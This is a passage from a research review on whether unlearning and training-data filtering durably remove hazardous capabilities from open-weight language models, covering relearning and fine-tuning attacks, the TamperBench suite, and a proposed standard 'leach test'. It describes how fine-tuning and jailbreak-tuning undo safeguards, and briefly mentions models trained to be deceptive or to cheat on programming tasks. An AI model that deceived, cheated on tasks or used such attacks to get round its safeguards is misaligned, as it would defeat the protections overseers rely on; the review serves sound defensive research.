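Under a strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the resulting weights contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed the year, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as if the year had been 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

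Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V, and apply unlearning to both.
3. Fine-tune the model on the facts in T.
4. Test it on the facts in V.

The facts in T give no information about those in V, so training on T can't teach the model V. It can only undo whatever was stopping the model from answering. If the model then gets V right more often than it would by guessing, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated names and birth years. A model with no earlier training on them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

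Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on false answers. The facts came from pretraining and included dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. Each set had 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's score on V after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Much of the forgotten knowledge still came back even when RMU was strong enough to badly damage the model's retained knowledge.

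The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would have regained about 28 of the 35 points that reflect real knowledge, which is still roughly four-fifths.

The random birthdays were an exception. The models had learned these by fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and after gradient ascent or training on false answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than guessing. RMU still left most of the birthdays recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, also uses facts added by fine-tuning, in this case about fictitious authors. A method that does well on TOFU may therefore do worse on knowledge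 from pretraining, where most dangerous knowledge would come from.

If training on T uncovers V, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden, but failing to uncover V is weaker evidence that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V. Deeb and Roger tested a harder case by making a model hide some birthdays while still giving others. Its score on the hidden ones fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because a skill such as programming does not divide neatly into independent facts.

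Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used a different method and similarly concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does. They tried to recover hazardous knowledge either without changing the weights or by training on very little material or unrelated material, so the model had little chance to relearn it. Several approaches restored most of what RMU had suppressed. NPO resisted somewhat better, but it had also done more damage to the model's general knowledge. Ordinary refusal training had much the same weaknesses.

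### Testing skills as well as facts

Proud and Fram looked at both in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a November 2026 study from the AI company Reflection. They wanted a method that a developer could use after finding a dangerous capability, that would survive attempts to reverse it, and that would leave neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

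The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. These were facts about geography, made-up film directors, and subjects such as Harry Potter, and the skill of programming in Perl, which was graded by running the model's programs. An edit counted as too damaging if, among other things, the model's success rate in either Python or Bash fell by at least 10 percentage points. The models were public and had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters, and most experiments used Qwen3-8B.

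#### The same fact in another form

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible but wrong place if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then had a weaker model suggest answers, and asked the copies whether each was correct. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

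The defended models clearly still contained the answers, but this method would not have helped an attacker much. Across all 159 questions, it gave the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the weaker model's own majority answer was right 85.2% of the time.

RMU had the same weakness. After the eight deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking the correct completion of a sentence above wrong ones fell to between 47% and 60%. But when the researchers compared how strongly the models answered "yes" to each candidate, the true answer came first for every fact. A developer who tested only one kind of question could easily conclude that unlearning had removed facts the model still stored. All 24 versions of RMU in this experiment also did too much damage to other abilities.

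#### Sudden damage and quick recovery

Removing Perl caused a different problem. When the researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the model's Perl skills declined slowly at first and then collapsed. It solved 93.9% of the Perl problems before unlearning and 45.5% at one point during it, but 11.4% just six training steps later. RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations towards random noise, caused a sharp drop within a single step.

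A sudden collapse makes it hard to stop an edit after the target skill is gone but before other skills are damaged. In three of five attempts to do this with an all-layer edit, Bash ability fell too far before Perl ability had dropped to the target level. The researchers then added Bash to the retain set, but the same thing happened in all five new attempts.

Editing a single layer reached the target without excessive damage in all five runs, while wider edits did so in at most two of five. However, the target was only to remove about half of the model's Perl performance. After training on just eight examples, each of the five edited models regained at least half of the performance it had lost. As with refusal training, such a quick recovery means that much of the skill must have survived.

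Other researchers have suggested that developers could avoid this trade-off by first finding the exact weights or internal features that hold a capability. Proud and Fram tried four ways of doing this, and none clearly beat less targeted edits. One lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed knowledge of other films. Another seemed to resist recovery better than RMU, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features.

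#### Edits lost to rounding

Developers usually store weights at high precision during training but often release them in a 16-bit format with fewer digits. In the format Proud and Fram used, rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. For a weight of 0.0123, the nearest values the format can store are about 0.00006 apart. A change of 0.00001 would round back to the original weight, while a change of 0.0001 would produce a different stored value.

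A gentle unlearning edit can be partly lost when the developer saves the model. In early experiments, unlearning made correct Perl programs less likely, but this effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training. A follow-up experiment with four methods was inconclusive.

Rounding can also undo much of an attacker's retraining. After the gentlest retraining that Proud and Fram tried, the 16-bit version lost about 82% of the recovered Perl performance, though the estimate was imprecise. After stronger retraining it lost almost nothing, so rounding is not a defence. Because rounding can change the result, a developer needs to test the exact version of the model that it will release.

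#### How far the results go

The experiments covered Perl and film directors rather than weapons expertise, and used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Some of the experiments were exploratory, and some reused questions that had helped the researchers choose their edits. The attacks that failed might succeed with a larger budget or different question formats.

These limits weaken the negative results less than they would weaken a claim of success. If a method can't reliably remove a harmless skill from a small model, a developer has little reason to trust it to remove a dangerous skill from a large one. Proud and Fram's conclusion that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today" is reasonable for the methods they tested, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

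### Do newer methods hold up better?

The most promising results come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who also have an explanation for why earlier methods fail. A model's activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few main directions, which many texts share. Unlearning methods mainly change the activations along these directions, and retraining quickly reverses the changes. According to their simplified theory, the share of the change in direction k that retraining reverses is roughly

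**1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)**

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent.

Xiao and colleagues therefore concentrate unlearning on the minor directions. They combined this with two earlier techniques and repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B:

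| Facts | Original score | Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | New combination | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | New combination | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| 20th-century dates | 68.4% | RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| 20th-century dates | 68.4% | New combination | 25.9% | 30.9% |

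With the new combination, the model still scored close to guessing after retraining, and its MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points. This is a large improvement for knowledge learned in pretraining, where earlier methods failed. The focus on minor directions explains only part of the improvement. Adding that idea to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and much of the full combination's gain came from an earlier technique that filters the training updates. The theory relies on a linear approximation of how the network learns, and the main results cover only retraining.

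Other 2026 papers report smaller or less thoroughly tested gains. *Spectral Unlearning* changes how training updates the weights, and *Not All Change Is Damage* adds another stage of training after RMU. Both report that less of the forgotten material comes back. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* kept the biology score at 36% after retraining on 60 examples, compared with 63% for NPO alone.

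Such results depend on how hard the researchers tried to recover the knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tried to make hazardous subjects harder to learn by weakening the signals that training uses to change the relevant parts of the network. After the same attack, their model scored 34.13% on WMDP biology, a model treated with ordinary RMU scored 34.83%, and an undefended model scored 65.36%. RMU had failed badly in several other studies, so this attack was probably too mild to show whether the new method is much better than RMU.

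*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that some models looked robust when retrained only on material they were meant to keep, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the retraining data included some of that content. One version of the attack recovered nothing from any model, so it could not be used to distinguish good unlearning from bad.

Several papers report failures of their own methods. *BLADE* (2026) outperformed seven other methods on one of its main tests before retraining, but its performance also fell afterwards. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tried to make the removal of deceptive behaviour resistant to retraining. In one model, about 4% of test answers were deceptive after retraining on ten examples, but more than 80% were after 25. In a second model, about 24% were deceptive after 25 examples.

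McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, likewise found that fine-tuning weakened their method, which aims mainly to suppress unwanted outputs. They suggest reapplying the edit after each round of fine-tuning. This could work for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, but not for downloaded copies.

### Bound in glass or painted over?

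Vitrification leaves the waste in the glass, so unlearning isn't different merely because it leaves knowledge in the weights. The comparison depends on how much effort it takes to extract each further piece of waste or knowledge. Water has to dissolve each part of the glass to release the waste in it, whereas stripping the paint off a lump of waste exposes everything underneath.

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU look much more like paint. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, models regained most of the facts in V without retraining on any of them. If the facts had been bound in separately, an attacker would have had to recover them one at a time, with more work for each additional fact. Perl's quick return after eight examples also suggests that the capability was only hidden.

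The right comparison is less clear for the method that Xiao and colleagues tested, since the facts in V mostly stayed lost. The facts may still be in the weights but need separate work to recover, which would be closest to glass. They may be gone, which would be a better result than vitrification can achieve with radioactive atoms. Or the method may only hide them, like a thicker coat of paint that this attack was too weak to strip. A stronger attack that recovered V without using any information about it would show that the method only hid the facts, but a failed attack would not settle the question.

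## Is a capability harder to recover if it was never trained in?

Usually it is. Models that never trained on a subject have withstood more fine-tuning than models that learned it and then went through unlearning, and in one experiment they withstood more than ten times as much. But these experiments tested only cheap attacks, so they are weak evidence about what an attacker with a large budget could do.

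### What each method leaves in the weights

Developers can try to keep a capability out of the released weights in four ways.

| Method | What the developer does | What may remain in the released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Leaves text on the subject out of the training data | Anything the model learned from text the filter missed, or from neighbouring subjects |
| Suppression during pretraining | Filters the data, and also trains the model at intervals to predict the removed text badly | The same traces, in weights that training has pushed away from the subject |
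| Confinement to removable parameters | Trains on the subject but directs what the model learns into a few parameters, then deletes them | Anything that leaked into the other parameters |
| Distillation after unlearning | Hides the subject in a finished model, then trains a fresh model to copy its outputs | Anything the outputs gave away |

Fine-tuning an unlearned model mostly recovers knowledge that the weights still hold. These four methods should leave much less to recover, so an attacker has to train the model on the subject. Tse and colleagues correctly write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated", but a model with good reading comprehension and knowledge of the neighbouring sciences may not need much training.

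The closest nuclear parallel to filtering training data is reprocessing, which extracts nearly all the plutonium from spent fuel before the remaining waste is vitrified. Both remove the dangerous material before the final product is made, but a filtered model can later acquire the missing information from published sources, while waste glass has no comparable way to regain plutonium.

### Filtering whole documents

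*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of document filtering, which aimed to produce models without the biology knowledge that the WMDP questions cover.

The filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged whether they were about the subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

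The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One used the strict filter throughout, another used the classifier in the final stage of training, and the baseline was unfiltered. The models were weak for their size because the team stopped training once the baseline could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

A model can score 46% on the standard WMDP questions just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this version. They showed no apparent overall loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

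The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted learning the subject throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not teach it to them either, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal response to dangerous text.

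O'Brien and colleagues report only that their models resisted an attack of up to 305 million tokens, not how many tokens would restore the lost performance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 305 million as the amount needed to restore it. They also estimate that the computing for one full run of the attack costs about $50, so an attacker could easily afford to continue for longer.

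O'Brien and colleagues accept this. They write that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be harder to get. They point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, but that sum includes writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the fine-tuning material as up to 25,000 papers. Collecting the data should cost far less than $200,000 if the relevant knowledge is already in published papers, but data could be a serious obstacle if that knowledge is secret or unwritten.

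Filtering did little when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given that summary. Circuit breaking made models bad at using such text, so combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues note that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it.

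They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' test scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test questions.

### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless as a whole and still contain a few sentences that teach a model something unwanted. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it. A developer can catch such passages by filtering tokens instead of documents.

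*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two approaches, using medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a related subject to keep. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the models' loss on medical articles, meaning how badly they predicted the text. An unfiltered model would have needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to do as well as the model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to do as well as the one trained on filtered documents. The token-filtered models also scored close to guessing on two medical exams, though their performance in biology fell only slightly.

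The advantage was much smaller once an attacker could fine-tune. The attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model's medical loss after filtering with placeholders as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for document filtering over other safeguards, but they used larger models, a different subject, and exam questions instead of loss. How much filtering helps therefore depends heavily on the filter and on what counts as recovery.

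Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, models filtered with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused few other questions. This is evidence against the worry that an ignorant model might not recognise a dangerous question well enough to refuse it. The model trained on filtered documents, however, had more trouble telling medical questions from others. The researchers think refusal training mainly requires a model to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which a model with a gap in its knowledge can still do.

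### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering leaves a subject out of the training data but doesn't train the model against it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether also training against the subject from the start works better than filtering alone. The subject was again medicine, and the models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters.

They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They then trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The ordinary training between these steps could repair much of the damage that gradient ascent does to a model's other abilities.

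Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
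| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the capability took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering alone. DETER is also the only method in the table for which the fine-tuning needed rose steeply with model size. The amount was still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 1.6 million words (at three-quarters of a word per token), or 16 long novels. Every model reached the target within the attacks tested.

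DETER did moderate damage to neighbouring subjects. The largest DETER model's loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with increases of 0.44 for document filtering alone and 1.01 for token filtering. Most of the damage was to medicine, the intended target, where its loss rose by 4.09. Biology loss rose more in the two smallest DETER models, but the researchers used weaker suppression at the largest size, which may explain part of the improvement with size.

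A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows how misleading a model's performance at release can be. Training software keeps a running record of recent updates and uses it to shape the next one. The researchers normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When both processes shared one record in a 113-million-parameter model, medical loss before fine-tuning rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, which looks like far stronger suppression. Yet recovering the capability took almost the same amount of fine-tuning, because nearly all the extra loss vanished in the first few steps. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

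### Confining a subject to parameters that can be removed

A developer may want the capability for its own use, or for trusted customers, but not in the public weights. *Gradient routing* can produce versions with and without the capability from one training run. Each training example normally adjusts weights throughout the network. With the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), the developer chooses which weights each kind of data can adjust, so that knowledge of an unwanted subject collects in one part of the network. The developer can then delete that part from the public version.

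Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a version of this to a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They set aside a small share of the parameters in every layer and let articles labelled as biology change only those. For some of the other articles, they switched the set-aside parameters off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network in the normal way on the remaining text, which had no reliable label.

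Gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the entire model is trained on it. With gradient routing, the set-aside parameters soon specialise in biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those parameters, and deleting them removes most of its effect. Shilov and colleagues measured how much remained in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

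In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers counted how many tokens of biology it took to match an unfiltered model's loss on biology articles:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training text, or about 137 million tokens. An attacker therefore needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had learned from, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. The method also slowed the learning of everything else by 5 to 6%.

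Recovery after document filtering took 85 million tokens here but only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, although both teams used the same kind of target. A likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, not on PubMed, so a filtered model could partly catch up by learning how medical papers are written, without learning as much medicine. Their results support this, since the DETER model still answered medical questions worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack, well after both had reached the target loss. On Wikipedia, by contrast, the unfiltered model had already learned the style, so a filtered model had to catch up by learning biology.

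In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer trains the model once and can then include or leave out any module. This took a fifth as much training as five separate filtered models. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. However, the researchers' fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, which they say represents a limited adversary.

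Other work adapts the idea to existing models. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove. The rest of the network stays frozen during the move, so any hazardous knowledge there would remain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, much larger than the others. The experiment added two small branches to each layer and used one of them to collect the habit of cheating on programming tasks. This shows that the technique can run at that size, but the experiment tested a habit introduced by new training, not knowledge from pretraining.

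### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Distillation trains a new model to reproduce an existing model's outputs. If unlearning has removed all trace of a subject from those outputs, the new model can't learn the subject from them. The old model's weights may still contain knowledge of the subject, but the developer doesn't release them.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model could match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps, so the evidence is more limited than it is for filtering.

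Starting from fresh weights is essential. When the experimenters instead fine-tuned the original model to copy one that had never been trained on the subject, the two models' outputs became nearly identical, but the fine-tuned model still relearned the subject much faster than the other model learned it.

Distillation also depends on how well the unlearning before it worked. In one arithmetic experiment, unlearning was poor, so the outputs still showed enough of the skill for the new model to relearn it quickly. Distillation also takes a lot of computation, though it adds less for companies that already distil their models to make them smaller. A variant that needs less computation adds random noise to the unlearned weights and repairs the damage by distillation. More noise makes the subject harder to relearn but lengthens the repair.

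### Does the advantage grow with size?

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that, before fine-tuning, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider at larger sizes. Unfiltered models get better at the filtered subject as they grow, while filtered models improve much less.

The evidence is mixed on how hard such capabilities are to recover. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models needed more fine-tuning, but recovery at the largest size still cost only $47 to $79 in computing. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing document filtering was no harder for the largest model than for the smallest.

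The protein result may not carry over to text models, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on data scarcity. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so the researchers did not count the effort of finding it. They were more encouraged by how little the models could infer about virus families missing from their training data. If that holds more widely, restricting access to the most dangerous data could make filtering more durable.

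The largest model in these pretraining experiments, from *Deep Ignorance*, has 6.9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few more in its prompt.

### What filters miss

No filter separates dangerous text from useful text cleanly. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their own classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by discarding more text, but this somewhat weakened everything else the model learned.

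A perfect classifier would not fully solve the problem either, because a model can learn a skill from text that never mentions it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved. In a small example from the protein models, further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between a filtered model and the original unfiltered one on a test involving viral proteins. The unfiltered model moved ahead again when it was given the same training, so the filter still had some effect.

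Glass producers can predict from a plant's feed how the finished glass will leach. Developers who filter training data are in a weaker position because, according to Tse and colleagues, research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. They may therefore discover that a filter has failed only after a long and expensive training run, and may have to start again.

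### Bodies of knowledge and propensities

Filtering seems to work better against knowledge than against *propensities* (tendencies to behave in a certain way). In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to filter unsafe content as part of a broader attempt to make models safe from the start. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of the filtered model by fine-tuning, these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models.

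O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, and it can assemble these behaviours from ordinary language. Seeing some bad examples may even help it learn what to avoid. This explanation fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis.

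Filtering also works only if the subject is broad enough. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that it works for whole scientific or engineering domains but not for some niche topics. They are unsure about skills such as hacking, where attack and defence use much of the same knowledge.

Results from AI companies are less impressive than those from *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This reduced the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and preserved useful abilities. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, that would be like falling from 55% to 45%, so the model would still know a good deal about the subject.

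OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is the most discouraging case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it before its release to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues report that this team found gpt-oss's data filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer implements the filter, but companies rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used, so it is hard to say what went wrong. The model also had a web browser during the biology training, which could have helped it make up for missing knowledge. Even after the fine-tuning, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. Those comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision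 to release it.

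## What would a leach test for model weights look like?

A leach test for weights would take the exact file a developer plans to release, attack it with a fixed set of methods and budgets, and measure how much of the removed capability comes back. Researchers have built most of the parts, but they use different budgets and units, and no two laboratories appear to have run the same test on the same model to see whether their results agree.

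| Part of the test | Waste glass (PCT) | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Crushed glass | The file as released |
| Attack | Pure water at 90 °C | A fixed set of ways to modify the model |
| Duration | Seven days | A budget of data, training steps and computation |
| Measured release | Boron, lithium and sodium in the water | The removed capability, tested with several kinds of question |
| Normalisation | Divide by each element's share of the glass | Divide by how much capability the safeguard removed |
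| Reference | EA glass, and a glass of known behaviour | Models whose resistance testers already know |

### The acceptance inequality

Proud and Fram wrote down what a removal method has to achieve. An edited model passes if it meets both of these conditions:

**ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε**

**max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all question formats f in F**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
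| θ₀, θ | weights before and after the developer's edit |
| ΔU | damage the edit does to skills the model should keep |
| ε | largest damage the developer will accept |
| A(B) | attack family: every attack allowed within budget B |
| F | the question formats in the test |
| M_f | score on the removed capability in format f |
| cast | rounding of the weights to the precision in which people use them |
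| τ | highest acceptable score after any attack |

The limit ε stops a developer from passing the test by wrecking the model. The ceiling τ applies to the worst result because an attacker needs only one working method.

The company that wants to publish a model without medical knowledge might set τ at 30% on a four-option medical exam, just above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose the model scores 27% after each of eight attacks and 45% after a ninth. The average is 29%, but the model fails, because anyone who uses the ninth attack gets a model that knows some medicine.

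The inequality also defines recovery cost as the smallest budget B at which some attack pushes the score above τ. Testers can try only a small fraction of the attacks in A(B), so the smallest budget at which they find a successful attack is an upper limit on the recovery cost. If every attack they try fails, they learn only that those attacks would need a budget larger than B.

### Which copy of the weights?

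Rounding and further compression are both reasons to test the released file. Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which storing each of an unlearned model's weights in four bits brought back forgotten information.

A leach test should measure what the model does, because the number of changed weights can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, rounding erased 37 to 41% of the individual weight changes that fine-tuning had made to several small models. Yet the number of responses that complied with harmful requests changed by no more than eight out of 200.

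The inequality is slightly too lenient because it rounds the weights after the attack. Rounding can undo some of the recovery, but an attacker can keep the unrounded weights. A stricter test would take the worst result across every precision at which the attacked model can run.

### A standard set of attacks

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published the closest thing to a standard suite, *TamperBench*, in February 2026. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. They call the suite the first unified framework for such tests, although *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had already offered software for evaluating open-weight models with and without an attack.

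Two of the nine attacks imitate harmless customisation. Six fine-tune the model on harmful material in different ways, and one alters the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging.

The team scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without that condition, the version of one model that scored as most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and a model that damaged would be little help to anyone.

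Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. For 14 of the 21 models, the worst attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts designed to get round its refusals. This attack averaged 0.84, only slightly more than ordinary harmful fine-tuning at 0.81 to 0.82. Even harmless customisation made models more likely to help with harmful requests. The main experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters, but larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where those with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93.

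The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full suite of attacks. On two of the models, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to under 10%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

A weaker test would have given a very different impression. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a much milder attack, one model's post-attack score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

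TamperBench would need changes before it could serve as a leach test for removed capabilities. So far its developers have used it to test whether models keep refusing, which gives little evidence of whether the models still have the knowledge. The developers say it can also test models that never learned a subject. Testers would then replace StrongREJECT with an exam on that subject, and the MMLU-Pro condition would matter less, because a badly damaged model would fail the exam anyway.

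The suite would also need more kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues list several that researchers have not yet studied alongside tamper-resistant training, including merging a model with another and training a new model on its outputs. Resistance to one kind of attack may not predict resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained three models to withstand the deletion of the internal signal behind refusal. The models still refused at least 89% of the time under that attack, while ordinary refusal training failed completely. But fine-tuning had overcome both kinds of training by the first check, after eight steps.

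### How long should the attack last?

Running every attack for the same length of time makes results comparable, as in the PCT, but a defence that withstands a short attack may fail under a longer one. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes to the model.

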